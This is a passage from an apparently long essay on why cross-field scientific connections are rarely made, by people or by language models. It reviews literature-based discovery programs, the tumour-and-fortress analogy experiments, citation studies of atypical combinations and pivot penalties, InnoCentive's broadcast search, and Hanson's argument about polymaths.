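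That makes five tested predictions, and there are surely others. Four held up in at least one experiment, while trials of magnesium gave conflicting results. The five are not a fair sample, so this high success rate can't be generalized. Thilakaratne and colleagues point out that researchers tend to test the candidate they think most likely to succeed, which leaves the accuracy of the other candidates unknown. Failed tests are also less likely to be published.

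### Kostoff's criticism and the field's answer

Kostoff thought others in the field had put most of their effort into producing candidate discoveries and very little into checking them. Kostoff, Block and colleagues concluded in *Literature-Related Discovery* (2007) that until recently most reported open-search methods "had not generated discovery". A year later, two decades after Swanson's first paper, Kostoff wrote that he knew of no major clinical trial of a hypothesis from the field.

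Kostoff's own group checked each candidate in four steps. They searched the main databases for papers that mentioned both ends of the connection, looked for citations between the two literatures, searched patents, and consulted experts on each side. Many published discoveries failed at the first step, partly because several programs searched the subject headings that indexers assign to papers instead of the text of the papers. If an indexer leaves out a heading, the program treats a link as missing even though an author has plainly stated it. Kostoff looked up the three examples given by the makers of a program called LitLinker and found earlier papers or a patent for each.

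A gap may also exist for a good reason. One program suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, because the disease has similarities to diabetes. Kostoff asked a specialist, who explained that the problem in Huntington's is with the release of insulin and that there was no reason to expect injections to treat the disease. Researchers had already given insulin to mice with both conditions, and Kostoff argued that the researchers would have noticed any improvement.

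Kostoff's own claims need the same scrutiny. He wrote that his group had "cracked the code" and generated hundreds of potential discoveries for each disease it studied. If even a few percent of those were real, easy connections would be plentiful, but his four steps check only whether an idea is new and plausible, not whether it is true.

In *The Place of Literature-Based Discovery in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, a chapter of the same book, Smalheiser and Torvik (2008) defend the field, though they do not answer Kostoff directly. They describe a closed search between microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, and Alu elements, a sequence that repeats throughout human DNA. There were 970 papers on microRNAs and 2,945 on Alu elements, with none in common. The program found 1,428 terms that appeared in titles from both sets. Smalheiser and Torvik spent about half an hour on the top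 100 and came across a neglected Russian report, which suggested a new way Alu elements might regulate genes.

They couldn't easily test the idea, because none of their grants covered the experiments. Emailing other scientists seemed unlikely to help, because investigators they had written to about two of their hypotheses had either not replied or sent a short dismissal. They concluded that nobody should judge a prediction by whether someone has tested it, since testing depends on money, equipment and other people's interests.

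This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because an untested prediction has not failed, but it doesn't address the candidates that were already in print. Smalheiser and Torvik also argued that one shouldn't judge predictions by whether they turn out to be true, since the method models the literature and not nature. They proposed measuring success by how many people use the tools. That is reasonable for a search engine, but a count of discoveries has to exclude false connections.

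### Testing programs against later papers

Time-sliced testing evaluates a program without waiting for laboratory results. Researchers choose a cut-off year and give the program only papers published before it. The program ranks pairs of terms that have not yet appeared together, and the researchers check which pairs do appear together in later papers. This tests the whole list of predictions instead of one famous case, and it lets researchers compare programs numerically.

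The best-known example comes from materials science. Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) trained a program called Word2Vec on 3.3 million abstracts. It represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words that had similar neighbours. The researchers ranked materials by how similar the lists for their names were to the list for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that can turn a temperature difference into electricity. They repeated this with the abstracts cut off at different years from 2001 to 2018. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, the top 50 materials were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

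The advantage fell to threefold when the comparison included only materials with a bandgap, an electronic property that suggests thermoelectric potential. Much of the eightfold advantage therefore came from picking the general kind of material a physicist would have considered anyway.

Scientists may also study a predicted material and find that it performs badly, so later study doesn't show that a prediction was true and useful. There is some evidence that the ranking reflected quality. It correlated with a standard measure of thermoelectric performance, and three of the top five materials from 2009 had favourable published measurements within about ten years. But a program can also do well by guessing what scientists will try next, which is often something similar to what they already use.

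A more serious problem is that time-sliced testing mostly measures whether a program can anticipate connections that people are about to make, while the missing-discoveries puzzle concerns connections that people overlook. If scientists studied a material within five years, they were probably going to find it without help. The test would count a program's prediction of a true connection as a mistake if everyone continued to miss that connection.

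The test works even less well in medicine, where two terms often start to appear together for trivial reasons. Elicit gives the example of "inflammation", which appears alongside many diseases. Pyysalo and colleagues tried time-slicing but gave it up because they couldn't separate meaningful links from chance mentions.

Newer work has not shown that methods that predict past discoveries can also predict future ones. Elicit reported in October 2025 that materials science still had no discoveries that someone had predicted from the current literature and then confirmed. Language models are also hard to test on past discoveries, because their training text usually includes the later papers. There is no reliable way to make a model forget those papers, and training a new one only on older text is too expensive for most academic groups. Researchers who ask language models for new uses of old drugs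 therefore need to test the suggestions with new experiments.

### What a random search would cost

Gwern's "daydreaming" search would draw random pairs of facts instead of starting from a subject. One model would propose a link between the two facts, and a second would score the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results would go back into the store of facts, so later draws could build on them. Gwern thought this meant there was no need to search groups of three or more facts, as long as at least one pair within the group was interesting. The scheme depends on the assumption that a good idea is easier to recognize than to produce.

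Gwern doubted that restricting the search to likely pairs would save much money, because the most distant pairs might be the valuable ones. Besides the guess of up to twenty times the ordinary cost, he suggested that a good solution might cost about a hundred times the ordinary cost per task. He based these figures on the human brain, which seems to use a lot of energy on background thought. They are not measurements, so they can't show the yield per pair.

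The underlying argument doesn't need the brain, however. Suppose examining a pair costs c, the second model passes on a share s of the pairs, each laboratory test costs t, and the yield per pair is y. If the second model never rejects a real connection, then:

cost per discovery = (c + s × t) / y

As an invented example, let c be one cent, s one in a thousand, t $1,000 and y one in a million. Each discovery then costs $10,000 in searching and $1 million in testing. Halving the yield would double both costs, so an unprompted search is expensive when good pairs are rare. Cheaper models would reduce only the search cost. A second model that passed on just one in 100,000 of the original pairs, without rejecting the real connection, would cut the testing cost to $10,000. Literature-based discovery has had cheap searches for decades, but it has never had a filter that accurate.

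### Few connections or few tests

The small number of discoveries made by computer searches is hard to interpret because, as Kostoff and colleagues pointed out, nobody knows how many the literature contains. Without that total, no one can say what share a program has found.

Some of the evidence suggests that easy connections are scarce, at least in crowded fields. The curcumin predictions were already in print, and so were LitLinker's three examples. When Pyysalo and colleagues went through a sample of their program's open-search results, the most common mistake by far was proposing a connection that experts already knew.

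The same sample also supports the other reading. Pyysalo and colleagues judged 17 of the 50 open-search candidates to be potential new connections. If the program offered ten candidates for each of its 194,693 entries, and a similar share looked promising, there would be up to 660,000 suggestions worth checking. The field has published roughly 25 hypotheses. This is a generous extrapolation. The judges came from the team that built the program, the searches started from only five subjects, and a candidate that looks promising may well be false. There would be 66,000 discoveries to make if one in ten were real, and 66 if one in ten thousand were. Nobody has tested enough candidates to rule out either figure.

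There are also ordinary reasons why nobody has. Smalheiser and colleagues note that the field mostly publishes where other computer specialists will read it, and that biology students don't learn to search systematically for hypotheses. For biologists who do look at the results, the more surprising predictions are more interesting but less likely to be true. If one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar one may help too, but that is too obvious to interest many researchers.

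The second reading therefore explains the lack of confirmed discoveries better than the first, although it doesn't show that easy connections are plentiful. Long before language models, these programs had much of what Patel thought should be enough, since they could store and search nearly every medical abstract. They produced more links than anyone could use but couldn't identify which ones were worth testing experimentally.

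## How often people notice a connection between things they already know

Swanson had to read two literatures before he could connect them, so his record provides little evidence about people who already know both halves of a connection. Alexander claimed that such people usually fail to join the halves. Psychologists have tested this since 1980 by teaching people one half of an answer, presenting the other half later, and recording who connects the two.

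### The tumour and the fortress

The usual test is a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

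*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) includes a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator has laid mines on them that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, sends one down each road, and has them all arrive together.

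Only 8 percent of the 50 students who read no story thought of the converging rays. Another 47 students read the fortress story, with a note that it might help, and 76 percent of them found the solution or part of it. But they could look back at the story at any time, so this experiment showed only that people can use an analogy when they are given one.

To test whether people would notice a connection, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorize three stories, supposedly for a study of recall, with the fortress story in the middle. After a short break, all the students got the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of those 12 (92 percent) solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, three (20 percent) solved it. Fewer than three may have noticed the connection, because two of them gave only partial answers and reported that they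 had not considered using the stories.

Both groups had recalled about three quarters of the fortress story, and all 27 students remembered its most useful detail, that the roads spread out like the spokes of a wheel. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the difference. Inability to apply the story doesn't either, since nearly everyone with the hint managed it. The gap of 72 percentage points represents people who had both halves of the answer in memory but didn't connect them until somebody told them to look.

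This counts against the conditional in Patel's puzzle, although the groups were small and the gap between success with and without a hint varied. When 17 students memorized the fortress story alone, 41 percent solved the problem without a hint and 76 percent had solved it after one. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical success rates of about 10 percent with no story, 30 percent with a story, and 75 percent with a story and a hint. Since 10 percent would have succeeded anyway, perhaps 20 percent noticed the connection. About 65 percent could use the story once they knew it was relevant, so fewer than a third of those people had thought of it themselves. Bauernschmidt later repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint significantly raised the success rate.

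The hint jogs students' memory, but it also narrows their search to three stories, which they can try in turn. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that this strategy would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything a person remembers might be relevant. In the experiment, the hint did the filtering for the students, a task that the literature-based discovery programs did badly.

### What makes people notice

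People notice the connection much more often when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students got a problem about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would crack the glass, and a weak one would do nothing. Without any hint, 81 percent thought of using several weak lasers, compared with one of ten students who had used other textbooks.

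Holyoak and Koh got the idea for their lightbulb story from a participant in one of the 1980 experiments, who said that the tumour problem had reminded him of an advertisement for repairing bulbs with lasers. They propose that a new problem reminds people of things that share features with it, and that the reminder is stronger when they share more features. A laser shares more features with an X-ray than an army does. If this is right, people are worst at noticing the connections the puzzle is about, because distant fields have few obvious features in common.

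Comparing examples also helps, up to a point. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave students the fortress story and one about a fire chief who has people surround a fire and throw buckets of water on it all at once. Of the students who wrote down how the two stories were alike, 47 percent then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 16 percent of those who summarized both stories but didn't compare them.

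In the next experiment, students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the tumour problem. The success rate among those who had compared two stories fell to 11 percent, about the rate expected from people who had read neither story. Most of them could still solve the problem after a hint, so they had not forgotten the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak blamed the change of context more than the passage of time.

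A later experiment was closer to teaching. Students studied three stories with the same solution and answered detailed questions about what the stories had in common. A week later, they were given the tumour problem, reworded to emphasize the rays arriving together. This time 17 of 23 students (74 percent) solved it without a hint.

| Experiment | What students did first | Solved without a hint | Solved with a hint |
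|---|---|---|---|
| Gick and Holyoak | Memorized three stories, one of them relevant | 20% | 92% |
| Gick and Holyoak | Memorized the relevant story alone | 41% | 76% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | Compared two relevant stories | 47% | 68% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | The same, then half an hour of other work | 11% | 71% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | The same, then a week's wait and other work | 7% | 47% |
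| Catrambone and Holyoak | Studied three relevant stories with guidance, then a week's wait | 74% | 91% |

The two percentages in the top row come from separate groups of students. In the other rows, the last column includes everyone who had solved the problem by the end.

Some of the rise from 7 to 74 percent came from rewording the problem to resemble the answer. In an earlier experiment with similar training and a delay of at most half an hour, 53 percent succeeded with the new wording and 18 percent with the old. A scientist facing a real problem doesn't have someone to reword it this way.

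The value of comparison is well established. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found that novice negotiators who compared two cases did markedly better than novices who studied the same cases separately. In *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) analysed 57 such experiments together. How often people notice a connection therefore depends heavily on how they learned the material, much as Kokotajlo suspected of the models.

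### An hour in a laboratory and years on a problem

Students in these experiments had an hour or so, no special interest in tumours and no reason to expect that a memory test had anything to do with medicine. A chance of noticing that is too small to show up in an hour can still matter over a career. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a scientist has one chance in a thousand of noticing a particular connection in any hour of work. An experiment with a hundred students would most likely record no successes. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, the chance that the scientist notices at least once is:

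1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86

The sum assumes that every hour gives a fresh and equal chance, which is optimistic. A person who has missed a connection for a month may have settled into a way of thinking that hides it. Gick and Holyoak saw a hint of this even in short sessions. Of the students who had no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2 percent of those with the fortress story did. Having one good idea seems to have made students less likely to think of others.

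Scientists also keep unsolved problems in mind, which might make them more alert to a useful fact when they come across it. The evidence on this is mixed. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading about the fortress, and this didn't make them any more likely to use the story. But in Christensen and Schunn (2005), which used other puzzles, participants returned to unsolved problems after coming across a relevant cue, although nobody had told them that the cues mattered.

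In other ways, the students' task was easier than a scientist's. The researchers had written the story to fit the problem, so a connection was certain to exist, and the students saw the two at most a week apart. Unlike Patel's imagined person, they were also given a problem to solve.

### Molecular biologists at work

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist then at McGill University, watched scientists at work instead of using the artificial puzzles. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He recorded their weekly meetings, where researchers present results and colleagues question them, because he found that many new ideas came up there. Coders went through 16 meetings and counted every analogy that someone used to explain or change an idea.

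The scientists made 99 analogies, or about six per meeting. Forty compared two things within the same organism and 57 compared one organism with another. Only two came from outside biology. In one, a scientist compared a chance result from a laboratory technique for copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

The scientists used both distant analogies to explain something to colleagues. The 23 analogies they used to form hypotheses all came from within biology, mostly from other organisms. For example, a researcher who wants to know what a gene does in the malaria parasite might look at a similar gene in clams. Some of these may still be cross-domain connections, since people who study malaria and people who study clams probably don't read each other's papers much.

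But the scientists often had help finding these analogies. For 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms, they had used a computer to search a database for genes with sequences similar to one they entered. The search showed them relevant cases they would not have thought of, which is the step where Gick and Holyoak's students failed. Scientists found most of the others through their general knowledge of how biological mechanisms work, which is a benefit of expertise. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists at these meetings frequently relied on similarities of structure, whereas people in memory experiments tend to rely on superficial ones.

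Dunbar also found that the scientists rarely remembered their analogies when he interviewed them after a meeting. This casts doubt on the famous stories of distant analogies, which mostly come from scientists' later accounts. Gick and Holyoak open their paper with one such story, in which the atom is compared to the solar system. Dunbar cites historians who argue that this comparison played no part in Ernest Rutherford's discovery, and suggests that scientists may often think of such analogies afterwards to explain a result. If so, people make fewer discoveries by connecting distant fields than their own accounts imply.

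The study's tape recordings can't show how many connections people failed to make. Two distant analogies in 16 meetings could mean that the biologists missed many useful ones, or that other fields had little to offer them. Dunbar also chose the laboratories for their success, so ordinary ones may do worse.

### Ideas that waited a long time

People who defend the baseline reply often cite historical examples. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed in 1858 that nature does something similar. Millions of people looked at maps on which South America fits against Africa before Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. Defenders argue that if connections this obvious can go unnoticed for so long, it is unfair to expect a language model to find one in a few years.

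The map example doesn't really show a failure to notice, because the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested in 1596 that the Americas had been torn away from Europe and Africa, only about a century after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. Wegener later added evidence from matching rocks and fossils on the two sides of the ocean. Most geologists still rejected the idea, largely because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, and they accepted it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor. Checking the connection took so long because it required data that maps could not supply.

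Natural selection is a better example, but the connection went unnoticed for much less time than it seems. Although people had bred animals for thousands of years, breeding shows only that selection can change animals, not that anything in nature does the selecting or that there has been enough time for large changes. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations tend to outgrow their food supply, and Darwin and Wallace both said he gave them the idea of a struggle to survive. Geologists were making the case for a very old Earth in the same period. The main pieces were therefore in place for about sixty years before Darwin and Wallace published the theory in 1858.

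During those sixty years at least two other people had the idea. William Wells, a physician, used it in 1813 to explain differences in human skin colour, and Patrick Matthew described it in 1831 in the appendix to a book about timber for warships. Hardly anyone paid attention to either, much as doctors later ignored Vosgerau's article on magnesium. Darwin acknowledged both men in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*.

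Four people in sixty years is a very low rate per person, given how many naturalists had read Malthus and knew how breeders worked. This fits Alexander's claim. But it is a respectable rate for a whole society, which needs only one person to notice a connection and others to listen. We also can't use such examples to estimate how many connections people miss, because everyone who tells these stories picks famous delays. They leave out the connections that someone made as soon as the necessary facts were known, and nobody can list the ones that no one has made yet.

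## Scientists who work outside their own field

The references in published papers show which literatures scientists combine. Several research groups have compared millions of reference lists to estimate how often scientists combine distant fields and how well the resulting papers do. Their figures cover ordinary scientists as well as famous ones.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers from every field of science. Whenever a paper cited articles from two journals, they counted those journals as a pair. To find out how often each pair would occur by chance, they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received. They then gave every pair of journals a z-score:

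z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A positive score means that scientists cite the two journals together more often than expected by chance, and a negative score means less often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. The second pair counts as unusual, even though chemistry and the life sciences are related fields.

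A paper that cites 30 articles has 435 pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper with its median score, which measures how conventional the paper is overall, and its 10th percentile score, which measures its more unusual pairs. A negative 10th percentile means that at least a tenth of the pairs are rarer than expected by chance. In the 1990s, only 2.67 percent of papers had a negative median, but about 41 percent had a negative 10th percentile. Scientists rarely build a paper mainly from unusual combinations, though they often include a few.

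The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning they were among the 5 percent most cited eight years later.

| | At least a tenth of pairs unusual | Fewer unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the more conventional half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Unusual pairs were associated with more hits in both rows, but the most successful papers added a few of them to a very conventional base. Teams did this more often. Half of the papers with three or more authors had a negative 10th percentile, compared with 36 percent of single-author papers. This makes sense if the easiest way to know a second field is to work with someone from it.

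Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter test. They looked at about a million articles from 2001 and counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs with little in common. Just 11 percent of the articles contained any new pair. Wang and colleagues called an article "highly novel" if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field.

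The odds that a highly novel article would become one of the most cited 1 percent in its field were 40 percent higher than for a comparable article with no new pairs. If ten in every thousand ordinary articles get that far, still only about 14 in every thousand highly novel ones do. The citation counts of highly novel articles also varied more, so novel work was riskier even though it was more likely to be highly cited.

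Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to overtake the others. The extra citations came from other fields and not necessarily from the writer's own. Because recognition can take this long, a count of recent cross-domain connections, whether made by people or models, will miss some that nobody has appreciated yet.

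### Outsiders do better, or worse

Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who took up biology and worked on cloning cells in the 1950s, is the sort of scientist people imagine when they talk about crossing fields. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses him as its example of novel research. Two large studies of how such scientists usually fare seem at first to contradict each other.

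In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) trained a statistical model on earlier publications to predict which subjects and journals scientists would combine next. Given one combination of subjects that led to a paper and one random combination, the model picked the real one more than 95 percent of the time. Most scientists, then, combine subjects that are already closely related.

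Shi and Evans called a paper surprising if their model had given its combination of subjects and sources a low probability. Among about ten million biomedical papers, nearly half of those with the most surprising combinations were in the top 10 percent by citations for their year.

They also compared three ways of bringing distant fields together:

- One scientist has published in an unusual mixture of fields.
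- A team combines people from different fields.
- Scientists from one field publish in a journal that belongs to a distant one, which Shi and Evans call an expedition.

The chance of a hit rose gradually with mixed careers and mixed teams, and much faster with expeditions. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The pattern also held in physics, but not in patents.

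The discouraging study is by Ryan Hill and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed about 26 million papers and more than a million patents to see what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals that a researcher's new paper cited with the journals that the same researcher had cited before:

pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

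Here u and v are lists of how often the new paper and the earlier papers cited each journal. The pivot is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the lists have no journal in common.

The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their papers had, and the drop was steep. Roughly 7 percent of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with roughly 2 percent of the papers furthest from it. Hill and colleagues called this the pivot penalty. They found it in nearly every field and at every stage of a career, and it had grown over five decades. It also applied to researchers who switched to COVID-19 in 2020, even though their results were in great demand.

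In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation. This worry is reasonable because novel papers take a long time to be recognized, but the delay would have to be very large to turn 2 percent into 7 percent.

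The most likely reason that outsiders have more hits in one study and fewer in the other is that the studies measure different kinds of move. In an expedition, the scientists may keep using their own methods and sources but publish the result for a new audience. In a large pivot, the researcher cites an unfamiliar literature and has probably left much of the old expertise behind. Hill and colleagues also found that papers with large pivots make little use of established combinations of knowledge, which Uzzi and colleagues had found in most successful papers. If this explanation is right, scientists benefit from taking their methods into another field but not from starting again there as beginners. Nobody has tested this directly, and Shi and Evans warn that they have not shown that expeditions cause the success.

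Most of these figures also leave out failed attempts. Shi and Evans acknowledge that their data omit ideas that outsiders couldn't get published. If journals hold outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' papers that they accept will be unusually good, and expeditions into other fields will look more successful than they are.

### An unusual pair of references is not a discovery

None of these studies counts discoveries. A biologist who cites a statistics journal for a standard test creates a citation between two fields without finding any new connection between them. Conversely, two specialists can publish in the same journals without knowing that their results fit together.

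Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested both kinds of measure on 230,854 physics articles, using papers by Nobel laureates and others that the American Physical Society had named as milestones as examples of novel work. Wang and colleagues' measure, which counts first-ever pairs, barely distinguished novel articles from the rest. Uzzi and colleagues' measure, which counts atypical pairs, overlapped with existing measures of how interdisciplinary a paper is. Fontana and colleagues suggested that policymakers should reconsider the evidence from both. Their test covers only physics, but the studies of all science also assume that an unusual reference list indicates a new idea.

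A paper by Altschul and colleagues, one of the most cited of all time, described a program for searching databases of proteins and DNA, the kind of tool Dunbar's biologists used to find similar genes. Shi and Evans's model put the paper in the 97th percentile for surprising sources but only the 15th for surprising subjects. The program was extremely useful and helped other people make discoveries, but it was not itself a surprising discovery about biology.

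Citations are also a poor measure of truth. Judged by citations, Vosgerau's neglected article on magnesium and migraine was a failure, while a mistaken paper that provokes hundreds of rebuttals is a success.

Nobel prizes might be a better guide to real discoveries. The prize-winning papers in Shi and Evans's data combined subjects in surprising ways, but their sources were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans blame the prize committees, which represent disciplines and may undervalue work that crosses between them. It is at least as likely that many of the greatest discoveries come from people who know one field extremely well. If so, Patel's puzzle gives too much weight to connections between distant fields.

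### Problems broadcast to thousands of scientists

A better count would start with definite problems, record everyone who tried them, and have someone check the answers. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses data like this from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems.

The problems came from the laboratories of 26 firms, whose own scientists had tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years. A firm worked with InnoCentive's staff to write a two- or three-page statement of the problem and the criteria for a solution. InnoCentive then emailed its members, who eventually numbered more than 80,000. Anyone could join. Solvers didn't know who else was trying, and the firm didn't know who had sent the entries it judged. The average prize was just under $30,000.

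Of 166 problems, the firms accepted solutions to 49, or 29.5 percent. That is impressive for problems that had defeated the firms' own laboratories. But each problem had many potential solvers. On average about 241 people opened the full statement and ten sent in a solution, so the success rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| Denominator | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 166 problems | 49 solved | 29.5% |
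| About 1,640 submissions | 75 won prizes | About 4.6% |
| About 40,000 readings of a problem | 75 led to a prize | About 0.2% |

Readers solved nearly a third of the problems that firms posted, though only about one reading in 530 led to a winning entry.

In a survey, winners said they had spent about 112 hours on their solutions, and entrants who didn't win said about 33. If that holds for everyone who submitted a solution, they spent roughly 61,000 hours altogether, or about 1,200 hours per solved problem. This excludes the time spent by the thousands who read a problem and gave up, and by the firms that wrote the problems and judged the answers.

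Jeppesen and Lakhani wanted to know whether outsiders had an advantage. They asked solvers to rate how far a problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), and 320 gave complete answers. They estimated that each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, which compounds to about 22 percent over the whole scale.

This advantage is modest, and the evidence for it is fragile. The simple correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The effect became clearer after Jeppesen and Lakhani adjusted for other differences between solvers and for who chose to enter, but it weakened when they left out people who worked in teams (p = 0.11). The average distance was 2.9, so most solvers stayed fairly close to what they knew. People who thought a problem was too far from their field presumably never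 entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some point distance would become a disadvantage.

Still, some of the winners worked in fields far from the problem they solved. One firm could not work out what an abnormality meant for the safety of a product under study, even after consulting toxicologists and other specialists. A protein crystallographer, who studies the shapes of proteins, solved the problem with methods common in her field. Another problem, about using a food-grade polymer to deliver an ingredient, had four different winning solutions, which came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, an expert on delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

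These look like the easy connections that the puzzle is about, because the crystallographer only had to see the problem and needed no new theory. About 72.5 percent of winners said they had based their solution at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. However, losing solvers reused old solutions about as often, and the survey doesn't show how many of the winners' solutions came from a different field. The share of wins that began as a ready-made answer from another field is therefore at most about 72.5 percent, and could be much lower.

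InnoCentive resembles the experiments with the fortress story. The crystallographer already had the method, as the students had the story, and the broadcast served as the hint that it might be useful. Without the email, she would have had no reason to think about toxicology. Solvers with fewer scientific interests were also slightly more likely to win once Jeppesen and Lakhani had allowed for distance, so the best outsiders were apparently specialists from another field rather than generalists.

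InnoCentive is therefore the nearest human counterpart to prompting a language model. In both cases, someone else poses the problem, decides what counts as an answer and checks the result. A fair comparison should also account for the number of attempts. InnoCentive's 29.5 percent is the success rate of a crowd, so it should not be compared with a single answer from a model. The rate per submission, 4.6 percent, is a closer match, although human solvers picked problems they thought they could solve, while a model usually has to try whatever it is given.

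Most of the problems, 117 in all, went unsolved. Hundreds of scientists looked at a typical problem, but usually nobody had an answer that the firm would accept. Some of the unsolved problems may have had no solution, or only one that required new research. The firms may also have kept their most important problems private, so the share solved might be different for problems in general.

### Why so few scientists look

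The economist Robin Hanson thinks the number of connections between fields that scientists have found is poor evidence of how many exist, because scientists have so little reason to look for them. In an essay on polymaths, he writes that he has spent his career learning one field after another, and that most of his contributions have come from applying the tools of one field to the problems of another. He says he has become more productive with age because he can combine each new field with all those he already knows.

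Hanson finds it odd that so few young people plan a career like this. He thinks one reason is that people struggle to believe that experts in other fields know very much. Someone who can get by on intuition in an area of life doesn't expect there to be much expert knowledge about it.

He attributes the rest to the way universities award prestige. Economists, for example, won't accept a result from expert psychology if it differs from the popular version they already know. And someone organizing a conference on the overlap between the two fields will usually invite the most eminent economists and psychologists, and leave out the less prestigious people who have specialized in the overlap. As a result, Hanson argues, different fields hold contradictory beliefs for decades without anyone resolving the contradictions.

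The essay gives no examples of Hanson's contributions, so a reader can't judge how many were real discoveries. His career is also a single case, chosen because it went well. Hill and colleagues' figures suggest that most researchers who move far from their earlier work do badly. Hanson's account and these figures can both be true, because he keeps his old tools when he learns a new field, but his experience doesn't show what would happen if everyone tried it.

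There is better evidence that changing fields early in a career is a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes face a penalty in admissions if they want to change discipline, even before they have any reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Those who get in are less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Admissions committees may therefore be right about the average applicant who wants to change discipline, even if they sometimes reject someone like Szilard.

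The evidence that journals punish novelty is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, a measure of average citations, was 18 percent lower than for comparable articles. They took this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work, but they looked only at where articles were published, and the writers may have submitted to less-cited journals from the start. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study of peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, which found no bias against novel papers. This evidence is more direct because it comes from the review process itself, but it can't rule out that scientists drop their strangest ideas before submitting them.

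Scientists behave as though familiarity is rewarded. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite sources close to the journal they are publishing in about six times as heavily as distant ones, probably to seem relevant to reviewers. Inventors, whose patents aren't peer reviewed by a discipline, cite distant sources at least as readily as near ones.

If Hanson is right that few people look, there could be many easy connections that scientists haven't made, but his argument doesn't prove that there are. Scientists may avoid distant fields partly because they or their colleagues have tried them and found that the search wasn't worth the effort. Low rewards and a low yield per pair would both lead scientists to stay in their own fields, and reference lists can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

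InnoCentive provides a little evidence here because it changed the rewards. Once firms offered money and reviewed the entries blind, people who would otherwise never have seen the problems solved nearly a third of them. At least some useful connections had therefore gone unmade until somebody asked for them. However, these connections linked known problems to possible methods, and the site did nothing to find connections where nobody knew there was a problem.

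Hanson proposes having language models do that part. A model would check whether what it knows about two distant fields conflicts, replace the conflicting beliefs with more consistent ones, then move on to the next pair. It wouldn't need a doctoral place or either discipline's approval to begin, though its results would still have to persuade people who care about credentials and approval. Hanson expects many obstacles and says the models may not yet reason well enough.

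## New uses for old drugs: language models on the kind of discovery the puzzle asked for

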